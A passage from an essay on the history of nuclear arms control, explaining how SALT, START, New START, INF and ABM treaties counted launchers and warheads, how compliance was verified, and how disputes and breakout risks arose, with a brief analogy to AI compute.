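The number of warheads in the force had more than doubled without any new silos. It could have risen further, because the United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. With seven on each Minuteman III, the same 1,000 silos would have held 4,300 warheads.

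The growth at sea was even larger. The 1979 launcher figures below come from data the two governments agreed on in June of that year. The warhead estimate assumes three warheads on each Minuteman III and ten on each Poseidon, the MIRVed submarine missile, which usually carried about that many.

| American missiles | Early 1970 | June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| of these, with MIRVs | 0 | 550 |
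| Submarine launchers | 656 | 656 |
| of these, with MIRVs | 0 | 496 |
| Separately aimed warheads | 1,710 | about 7,270 |

The Soviet Union started deploying MIRVs later, but by June 1979 it had them on 608 of its 1,398 ICBM launchers and 144 of its 950 submarine launchers. It then had 2,504 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) in all. In September 1990 it had 2,500, but they counted as 10,271 warheads under the rules of START I. The American figures for 1990 were 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) likewise puts each side above 10,000 warheads before START I took effect.

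The United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III two years before signing SALT I, so the agreement did not start this growth in warheads. It may have encouraged the growth, because a party that could not add launchers had more reason to put more warheads on those it had. But without the freeze, the two sides might have added launchers as well as warheads. The ceiling was easy to check and both sides broadly kept to it, but warheads per launcher still rose, much as algorithmic progress raises the capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce.

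### SALT II counted what a missile had done in tests

SALT I had a five-year term, and the two sides went on observing it while they negotiated a successor. According to the Aerospace Corporation history, the framework they agreed on at Vladivostok in 1974 allowed each country 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Unlike in 1972, the total was the same for both countries and included heavy bombers.

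Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979 that kept these figures and added two more limits within them. The overall limit was to drop to 2,250 in 1981.

| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,250 | ICBM launchers, submarine launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, MIRVed aircraft-borne missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
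| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs alone |

These sub-ceilings required each side to tell a silo with a MIRVed missile from one without. Satellite images cannot show this when the silo lid is closed, but radars can track how many objects a missile releases in a flight test. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type as MIRVed if a party had ever flight-tested that type with two or more independently aimed re-entry vehicles, even if some missiles of that type carried a single warhead. Once a party had tested a type of launcher with such a missile, all launchers of that type counted too.

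The rule overcounted by design. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked too much like silos for the MIRVed SS-19, so the treaty counted every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. For later conversions, the two kinds of launcher had to look different from outside.

Past testing also limited the number of warheads, since no existing type of ICBM could carry more re-entry vehicles than its owner had tested on it by 1 May 1979. The limit was ten for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and six for the SS-19. The limit for the Minuteman III would have been seven, but the United States promised to stay at the three it had deployed. Submarine-launched missiles could carry up to fourteen.

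The drafters expected attempts to get round these limits. A missile could simulate releasing extra warheads in a test, so the treaty counted each simulated release against the maximum. A party could also make room for more warheads by shrinking them, so the treaty set minimum weights for re-entry vehicles. Each side could introduce only one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5%.

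SALT II did not limit total warheads directly, but its limits on missiles and on warheads per missile implied a very high ceiling. A party that deployed all 1,200 MIRVed missiles it was allowed, with ten warheads on each of 820 ICBMs and fourteen on each of 380 submarine missiles, would have had 13,520 warheads.

Bombers were hard to count because one airframe can do several jobs. A bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted towards the 1,320 ceiling, but a similar aircraft without them did not. The treaty required "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers built like heavy bombers, and undertook to alter them visibly within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Among bombers already in service, cruise-missile carriers had only to look different;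 the difference did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The United States marked its B-52 cruise-missile carriers with a rounded fairing where the wing met the fuselage.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Carter asked it to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each government said it would not undercut the limits as long as the other showed the same restraint. The United States observed the main ceilings until 28 November 1986, almost seven and a half years after signing and eleven months after the treaty would have expired had it come into force. On that day it put its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles into service and exceeded the 1,320 limit.

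The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II's limits on further growth more fully than its required reduction. In 1985 President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, decided to dismantle a Poseidon submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not take the United States over the limit on MIRVed missiles. But the Soviet Union never reduced its delivery vehicles from 2,504 to 2,250, since the unratified treaty did not oblige it to.

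### START I gave every missile an agreed number

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, was the first of these agreements to limit warheads as well as launchers. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. Within that total, the treaty text in the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* allows no more than 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. The treaty also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons.

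The limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs was aimed at the Soviet SS-18. Each missile carried ten warheads, so the limit allowed 154 missiles, half the existing force of 308. Most of the other limits let each side choose its own mix of weapons, but this one was meant to cut a weapon that the Americans thought made a first strike more tempting.

The parties calculated warhead totals under the 6,000 ceiling from launchers instead of counting individual warheads. As the Congressional Research Service explains, each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a working missile, and multiplied the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads that an agreed database attributed to that type. For most types, that was the maximum number its owner had tested.

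A party could understate the capacity of a large new missile by testing it with only a few warheads and keeping room for more. The treaty therefore set a minimum attributed number for many new types, equal to 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest tested re-entry vehicle, rounded down. A missile that could throw 4,000 kilograms, with re-entry vehicles of 300 kilograms, had to count as at least five warheads (0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 = 5.3), even if its owner had tested it with three.

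The treaty also gave each side ways to check these numbers. Each side had to broadcast telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground in flight, during every missile test and hand over the tapes afterward. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry except on up to eleven tests a year. Telemetry helped the other side work out a missile's throw-weight and how many re-entry vehicles it was built to release. Inspectors could also examine a deployed missile at its base to confirm that it carried no more than its attributed number of warheads.

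The mobile missiles that SALT I had left out were now covered by detailed rules, which made them verifiable but required far more intrusive monitoring than silos had. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten in each. On request, a party had to move a sample of them into the open within 12 hours and leave them visible to satellites until 18 hours after the request. Monitors stationed at the factories counted new mobile missiles as they came out, and each missile carried an identifying mark.

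Bombers counted as far fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry twenty, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry sixteen. This discount applied only up to a set number of aircraft (150 American, 180 Soviet). A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry sixteen or more weapons. The usual argument for the discount was that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack because they take hours to arrive and face air defences. The discount also meant that the limit of 6,000 warheads was not a real maximum. With 4,900 missile warheads and 110 cruise-missile bombers, the United States would have counted as having exactly 6,000 warheads but could have carried 7,100.

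### New START counted warheads on the missiles themselves

START I expired in December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit) sets three limits for each side:

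- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

The third limit covered empty silos and submarine tubes, which a party could otherwise have kept in large numbers and filled in a crisis. There was no limit on the number of spare missiles, but they had to stay at declared sites.

New START dropped the attributed numbers for missiles and counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each one, so two missiles of the same type could have different totals. But it counted each bomber as one warhead. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would have found none, and the negotiators had to choose an arbitrary number.

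The rules of the four agreements give very different results for the same weapons. Suppose the United States had 50 silo-based missiles, each carrying four warheads but of a type tested with ten, and 20 bombers, each able to carry twenty cruise missiles. With the bombers fully armed, the force would have 600 weapons.

| Agreement | How the force would count |
|---|---|
| SALT I | 50 launchers; bombers outside the agreement |
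| SALT II | 70 delivery vehicles, all within the 1,320 sub-ceiling |
| START I | 70 delivery vehicles and 700 warheads (50 × 10 + 20 × 10) |
| New START | 70 delivery vehicles and 220 warheads (50 × 4 + 20 × 1) |

Because the number of warheads could now differ from missile to missile, checking it required inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the quota as 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases. At a missile base, the hosts first gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts had to show that the number listed for it was correct.

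Inspectors checked one missile at a time, but they could provide a meaningful check on hundreds because the hosts did not know in advance which one they would choose. If a country had secretly overloaded 10% of its missiles, ten random choices would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 5% overloaded, the chance would be 40% in the first year and 79% over three years. Cheating on a small scale could have gone undetected for a while, but it would have added few warheads. A country with 400 single-warhead missiles that put two extra warheads on 5% of them would have added 40 warheads, less than 3% of the ceiling. These detection odds assume that all ten inspections each year went to missiles and that the hosts had no time to unload the extra warheads first.

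Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. The shared database listed each missile's location, so finding a missile anywhere else was evidence of a violation, even without a count of the whole force. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory. Telemetry mattered less because tests no longer determined the count, and the two sides exchanged it only by mutual agreement.

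### The warheads outside the count

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile, so a country could comply by removing warheads, a practice called downloading, while keeping both the missiles and the removed warheads. If 400 missiles built for three warheads carry one each, their owner can put back 800 warheads without building new missiles or silos. START I had also allowed downloading, but within quotas, and in several cases it required the owner to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. New START did not require this. Obama and Medvedev had agreed at the outset that the treaty would not cover warheads in storage.

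This reserve made breakout from New START easier than the treaty's low ceiling suggests. Loading hundreds of missiles takes months or longer, and inspections would probably have revealed it early. The other side could also have loaded its own reserve in response. But it would have had much less time to respond than if its rival had needed to build a fleet of missile submarines, which takes years.

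The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. It is harder to establish how much of the reduction was due to the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argued in 2010 that Russia would probably shrink its forces with or without an agreement. American officials later complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of the new kinds of long-range weapons Russia was developing. Supporters valued the inspections and data at least as much as the cuts. General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, testified in 2019 that the treaty made the future size and structure of Russia's forces more predictable.

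### Suspension, expiry and the months since

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The two governments still extended New START by five years in 2021, the most the treaty allowed. On 21 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped providing data and refused inspections. The United States withheld its data in return.

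Each side could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and so judge fairly well whether the other was within the launcher limits of 700 and 800. But the two sides could no longer confirm how many warheads were loaded, so for its last three years the warhead ceiling of 1,550 depended largely on promises and intelligence estimates.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode by two arms control specialists (Lewis and Stein, 2026), described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. According to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ citing the Russian state outlet RT, Moscow offered to observe the warhead limit for one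 more year and says that Washington did not reply.

If the handshake deal existed, it ran out in August. That month the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, and that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, offered another explanation in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He said Washington had declared that it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", which probably refers to the warheads it could load back onto its missiles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia has a reserve of its own. Without data exchanges or inspections, neither side can easily tell whether the other has begun to use its reserve.

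China's absence is now the main obstacle to a new ceiling. China has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Beijing wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. The disagreement resembles Japan's quarrel over the naval ratios, since equal limits would let China build up, while unequal limits would rank it below the other two by treaty.

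Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons at their first joint summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit with calls for fewer nuclear* (2026) reported that analysts had expected little from the meeting. The White House said afterwards that the three countries would hold talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks. The leaders announced no limit on launchers or warheads.

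## Bans on a kind of weapon

The launcher ceilings of the 1970s did little to stop each missile from becoming more dangerous. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that Washington and Moscow had argued over numbers while neglecting qualities such as speed, accuracy and the number of warheads available for each target. These qualities affect how feasible a first strike is.

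A ban on a type of weapon deals with such a quality directly and, like the maximum size for battleships, lets the parties avoid arguing over ratios. But they have to agree on how to define the type, and each party would like the definition to exclude its own best weapons.

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from about sixty states, broke down over how to define offensive weapons. Many delegates wanted to abolish the weapons most useful to an aggressor, and the conference asked committees of military experts to identify them. Britain and the United States called the submarine offensive and the battleship defensive, while several countries with few battleships said the opposite. The French would class only the heaviest tanks as offensive. The Germans, whom the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to own any tanks, wanted to include all of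 them. The experts never agreed on a list, and their effort had already failed when Hitler took power. His government would probably have wrecked the conference anyway. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year.

An agreed limit is also of little use if nobody can tell which side of it a weapon is on, though the people who say a limit can't be verified are sometimes people who don't want one. In the 1980s senior US Navy officers opposed limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea, partly because these look the same as conventional ones and a navy could secretly convert one into the other. Myers (1989), in *Political and Technical Verification Issues of Limitations on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles*, found no technical barrier to adequate verification. Myers, who was a naval officer himself, advised the Navy to defend the missile as useful instead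 of calling a limit unverifiable.

### Two offers to ban MIRVs, 1970

A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus, which changes course slightly before releasing each one. Engineers have to test this in flight many times, and the other side can watch the warheads separate on radar. Outsiders could not see what was inside a closed silo, so flight testing was the last stage at which they could detect a MIRV programme. To check a ban on deployment alone, inspectors would have had to look under the nose cones of missiles picked at random, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

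Even a test ban needed to cover more than MIRVs. The Soviet Union was developing a simpler weapon, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), which scatters several warheads around a single target. MRV tests could have hidden work on MIRVs, so a reliable ban would have had to stop both. It would also have had to cover manoeuvring warheads, and preferably would have confined missile tests to agreed ranges and required advance notice.

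There was little time left to ban MIRVs. *SALT*, a Time article from the months before the talks began, described the American MIRV as practically operational and the Nixon administration as divided. The Pentagon wanted to press ahead, while Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, wanted the talks to take up a ban on MIRV tests first.

In the spring of 1970 each side offered a MIRV ban that the other was bound to dislike:

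| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

Only the United States had tested a MIRV. The American offer would have let it keep building and storing a weapon it knew worked, while the Soviet Union could never have tested one. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union finish its tests and catch up, while the United States would have had to trust that no Soviet factory was making MIRVs.

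*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, presents the disagreement as one about verification. The notes describe testing and deployment as the easiest activities to verify, and say the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment without the inspections needed to check those limits. This describes the Soviet offer fairly, but the notes do not mention that the American offer did not limit production.

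A member of the American delegation later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegates had asked to add a production ban to their offer while keeping the demand for inspections. Washington refused. The delegate thought the offer was plainly unacceptable to Moscow without the production ban.

The Soviet side also had a strategic argument. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* describes a meeting on 27 April 1970 at which Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, argued for a ban on producing multiple warheads and denied that they made deterrence more effective. He said that people who claimed they did were reasoning as if missiles in fixed silos were the only weapons. He added that submarines would survive an attack, and that with early warning the silos might already be empty when the enemy's warheads arrived.

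Participants disagree about whether a ban was possible. The delegate said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the United States ahead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed the Soviet leaders were not ready for one. The officials' opinion is second-hand and after the fact, and Kissinger had his own policy to defend, so neither account settles the question. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, sides with the critics and calls the policy Nixon's and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, some officials and outside experts were still arguing in December 1970 for a complete ban on testing and deployment, which Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected.

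Many people later assumed that the chance to ban MIRVs was lost for good when the first ones entered service in 1970, but Potter (1977) called this a myth in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*. START II partly supports him, since the two governments agreed in that 1993 treaty to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles. But they could do so only because Moscow had by then admitted inspectors.

The MIRV ban proposed in 1970 failed because of political choices in Washington and Moscow. Cheating played no part, since the ban never took effect, and a broad test ban could have solved the problem of distinguishing MRVs from MIRVs. The 1972 agreement limited neither MIRVs nor warheads, according to a Defense Department history.

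### START II and the land-based missiles

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. The treaty lowers each side's total to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads by 1 January 2003, and allows none on land-based missiles of a type counted as carrying more than one. After that date, it bars both sides from producing, flight-testing or deploying such missiles. It still allows MIRVs on submarines, up to 1,750 warheads per side.

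START II banned multiple warheads only on land-based missiles because MIRVed missiles in silos give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The United States had 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, so an attacker could have destroyed 500 American warheads with 100 of its own. If those 500 warheads had been on single-warhead missiles in separate silos, the attacker would have needed 1,000, more than a quarter of the warheads START II allowed it. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this argument to the Senate in 1995. He added that owners of MIRVed missiles in silos have more reason to fire early because they stand to lose so much if they wait. The argument applies much less to missiles on submarines, which are hard to find at sea.

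The ban applied the same rule to both countries but fell mainly on Russia. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's ratification report, *START II Treaty* (1995), gives estimates that land-based missiles carried 58% of Russia's strategic warheads and 23% of America's in December 1994. When Bush proposed the ban in January 1992, Yeltsin accepted it in principle but called the plan inequitable. The Americans then agreed to deeper cuts in their submarine warheads, where they were stronger. Banning a type of weapon removes the need to agree on a ratio for it, but countries can still argue over what else to cut to make their concessions comparable.

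Both countries wanted to save money by keeping some of the missiles and silos they already had, which complicated the rules:

| Missile | Warheads | What START II required |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Russia) | 10 | Destroy every missile or use it as a space launcher; convert up to 90 of 154 silos and destroy the rest |
| SS-24 (Russia) | 10 | Eliminate or convert the launchers |
| SS-19 (Russia) | 6 | Keep up to 105, with one warhead each |
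| MX (United States) | 10 | Eliminate or convert the launchers |
| Minuteman III (United States) | 3 | Keep, with one warhead each |

A party could normally download, or remove, at most four warheads from a missile, so it could not turn a ten-warhead missile into a single-warhead one this way. An SS-19 had to lose five to be left with one, and in the last weeks of 1992 Russia got an exception for 105 of them, on condition that they stayed in silos that had already held SS-19s when START I was signed. A party could not put warheads back on a downloaded missile, but it could keep the bus that had carried them.

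Keeping the bus was cheap but weakened the ban. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee calculated that Russia could return five warheads to each of 105 SS-19s, or 525 in all, over a short period, and called this one of the treaty's most obvious openings for breakout. The United States was likely to replace the buses on its Minuteman missiles, so it could not have responded in kind without a massive refit. The committee urged the government to store the old buses, and counted on spare warhead capacity on Trident submarine missiles in the meantime.

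The other concession of December 1992 let Russia reuse 90 SS-18 silos for a much smaller single-warhead missile, the SS-25, provided that no missile placed in them had a launch canister wider than 2.5 metres. The committee judged that cheating would be very difficult, because Russia would have to change a converted silo back, obtain an SS-18 from a secret store, and transport, install and fuel it without being noticed. It was less comfortable about a smaller gap in verification. Inspectors would see the required conversion but not any later work, so Russia might fit the silo for a missile other than the one it had declared.

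The exceptions added substantially to the expected cost of verification. The United States' preliminary estimates were $12.6 million for verifying the silo conversions and $2.8 million for verifying the destruction of missiles and their canisters.

START II never entered into force. The US Senate approved it in January 1996. The following year the two governments agreed to move the final deadline from 2003 to the end of 2007, a change that also needed approval. The Russian parliament approved the treaty only in April 2000, on the condition that the United States accept the new deadline and several agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never took up. The United States then left the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. On 14 June 2002, one day after that withdrawal took effect, Russia declared START II dead, and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)* gives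 the end of the 1972 treaty as Russia's reason. Political decisions about a different class of weapon therefore ended START II before anyone had a chance to cheat on it or argue over its definitions.

The United States later adopted most of the ban on its own. It retired the MX in 2005, and by 2014 it had one warhead on each Minuteman III. Russia instead kept some of its SS-18s, introduced a new MIRVed land-based missile, the Yars, and has been developing another, the Sarmat, to replace the SS-18.

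### The INF Treaty and the advantages of zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987 abolished a class of missile. Under the text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years of the treaty's entry into force. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

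These missiles could reach their targets so fast, or fly so low, that leaders would have had almost no time to decide on a response. Moscow began to deploy one, the SS-20, in 1976. In 1979, NATO decided to station similar American missiles in Europe while offering talks. Gottemoeller, later the chief American negotiator of New START, tends to see the value in treaties, but in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* she credits the American build-up with changing Soviet minds, since Moscow itself then faced a strike without warning.

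The treaty banned missiles according to their range and basing, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to tell the two apart. A missile banned on land was legal at sea or on an aircraft.

A ban is easier to verify than a low limit. Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile missiles and a party hides 20 more. A satellite photograph of one of the extra missiles wouldn't prove a violation, because it could be one of the legal 100. The other side would need to see 101 missiles at once, or to have marked every legal missile so that it could recognise an illegal one. Under a ban, one photograph of a missile is enough to prove a violation. If each of 20 hidden missiles has a 5% chance of being spotted in a given year, the chance of spotting at least one that year is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

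A complete ban also ends the legal crew training, base maintenance and test flights that a party could use to hide extra missiles, and a force that is never tested becomes less reliable over time. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee made a similar point about the rail-mobile SS-24, which had been among the hardest Soviet missiles to count. Under START II's ban, a single sighting away from a space launch site would have been a clear violation.

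The INF Treaty's total ban still required inspectors, because one permitted missile looked too much like a banned one. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover, and the first stages of the two looked much alike from outside. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* records that American monitors were stationed permanently at the factory gate from July 1988, with a Soviet team at a plant in Magna, Utah. The monitors at Votkinsk could measure what came out and check that a canister large enough for an SS-20 did not contain one. Teams also visited declared bases, watched missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits afterwards. By the end of 1995, the American inspection agency had carried out 468 INF inspections.

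Inspections ended in May 2001 under the treaty's terms, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. The ban was permanent, but from then on each side could check compliance only with its satellites and other intelligence.

### The range of the 9M729

Russia had grown unhappy with the INF Treaty before violating it. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the former US under secretary of defense Eric Edelman described Russia's complaints that China, Pakistan and others were building missiles of the forbidden ranges, while the treaty bound only Russia and the United States. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised the matter with his American counterparts in 2005 and 2007, and Robert Gates told him that the United States would not support discarding the treaty. No other country accepted a joint US-Russian proposal to extend the ban. Edelman believes that Russia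 decided around 2008 to develop forbidden missiles without leaving the treaty.

The quarrel was over a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Gottemoeller writes that Washington learned of the programme after 2010, and that she raised it with Russian officials more than twenty times between 2013 and 2016. At first they did not acknowledge that the missile existed; later they did, but said that it was not of intermediate range. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launch canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit.

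The treaty defined the forbidden range exactly, but a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, which cannot be seen by looking at an empty tube on a parade ground, so the evidence had to come from flight tests. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 from a mobile one. The treaty permitted longer flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The officials said Russia had used this exemption to develop a missile for use on land.

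The United States persuaded its allies but never published most of its evidence. Russia responded with its own accusations, including one about an American missile defence site in Romania, whose launchers resemble those that ships use to fire cruise missiles. Edelman regards the accusations as an attempt to distract from Russia's violation, but they relied on the same weakness in the boundary, since equipment that was legal at sea became suspect on land.

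The United States withdrew in August 2019. If the American evidence is right, Russia cheated and the United States caught it, though perhaps some years after the programme began. The treaty had no way to settle a dispute over range once one side denied the facts, and no inspectors to send, but it ended because the United States chose to leave. Edelman gives two reasons for leaving: it made no sense to stay in a treaty that only one party was obeying, and conventional missiles of these ranges might help to deter other countries, a reason that would have applied even if Russia had complied.

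### Missile defences and the meaning of "currently"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences because they could restart the race to build offensive missiles. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its first strike, the other would have to build more missiles. When President Johnson explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, the Soviet leaders were baffled that anyone would want to limit a defence, but they agreed to do so five years later.

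The treaty, whose text the US State Department published with an official commentary, forbade a defence of the whole national territory. It allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The other limits applied to characteristics, and they covered development and testing as well as deployment:

- no ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land
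- no launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time, and no rapid reloading
- no giving other missiles, such as those for use against aircraft, the ability to stop strategic missiles, and no testing them "in an ABM mode"
- new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward

The restrictions on testing limited interceptors in the way a MIRV test ban would have limited warheads. An anti-aircraft missile and an ABM interceptor may look similar, but a test against a target that flies like a strategic missile is hard to pass off as an anti-aircraft test. In *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation listed the events it would count as ABM testing, including flights to altitudes where no aircraft could be the target.

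Radars were useful to limit because a large one takes years to build and is easy to see. The parties also agreed to measure a radar's strength by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna's area in square metres. They agreed not to deploy modern electronically steered radars above three million on this scale, with exceptions that included radars for tracking objects in space. A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres would reach the limit at 30 kilowatts.

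The Soviet Union used this exception to excuse the treaty's clearest violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* places it 800 kilometres from the nearest border, whereas the treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1984, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Moscow's excuse rested on the radar's purpose, which an outside observer could not check, although its location and direction were visible. The treaty still worked in this case, because the United States saw the violation well before the radar could have served a national defence and had it reversed.

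The dispute over future technology did more damage. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under one of the agreed statements, specific limits on any later systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, would be subject to discussion and agreement.

In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to develop defences in space, and argued that the word "currently" confined the ABM Treaty's definition to the technology of 1972. On this new reading, the ban on testing in space would not apply to lasers, and the two sides would only have to discuss limits before deploying them. On the traditional reading, the definition covered anything that could stop strategic missiles, and the list of components only gave examples from 1972. Testing space-based lasers would then be as illegal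 as testing space-based interceptors, and the agreed statement would apply only to new devices at fixed sites on land. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* printed the disputed clauses that October.

The traditional reading seems stronger, since it would be odd for a treaty of unlimited duration to let any new invention escape its ban on testing. Congress insisted on that reading when it approved money for tests, and the Clinton administration accepted it in 1993. But the dispute shows that drafters must choose between defining a type of weapon by its components, which lets new technology escape the ban, and defining it by function. A definition by function covers new technology but requires the parties to judge what each device is for.

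### Where a permitted interceptor ends

By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, to protect troops and allies abroad. The ABM Treaty allowed these as long as they could not stop long-range strategic missiles. But a faster interceptor can defend a larger area and is more plausible as a defence against long-range missiles, and the treaty gave no figure for separating the two kinds of defence.

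On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements clarifying which missile interceptors the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The agreements permitted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second if no party tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The two limits on targets are nearly equivalent, because a ballistic missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. An intercontinental missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres needs about 7 kilometres per second.

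The negotiators could not agree on a boundary for faster interceptors. The agreements applied the same limits on test targets and banned these interceptors in space, but they left each government to judge for itself whether a particular system on land, at sea or in the air complied with the treaty, even though the two sides had disputed these cases most.

American opponents objected to drawing any line between permitted and banned missile defences. In its 1995 report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recorded that some members feared the government would weaken defences for troops abroad to keep them legal, while others opposed any programme that put the ABM Treaty at risk. President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, and they did not enter into force.

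North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, and President Clinton sought to amend the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a limited national missile defence. Russia did not agree. President George W. Bush wanted a larger defence than Clinton had sought, and in December 2001 he gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. He made a political decision to leave because the treaty still forbade what he wanted to build. Moscow had already given up the Krasnoyarsk radar, and both sides had stayed in the treaty despite their arguments over lasers and interceptor speeds.

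## Limits on measured performance and on research

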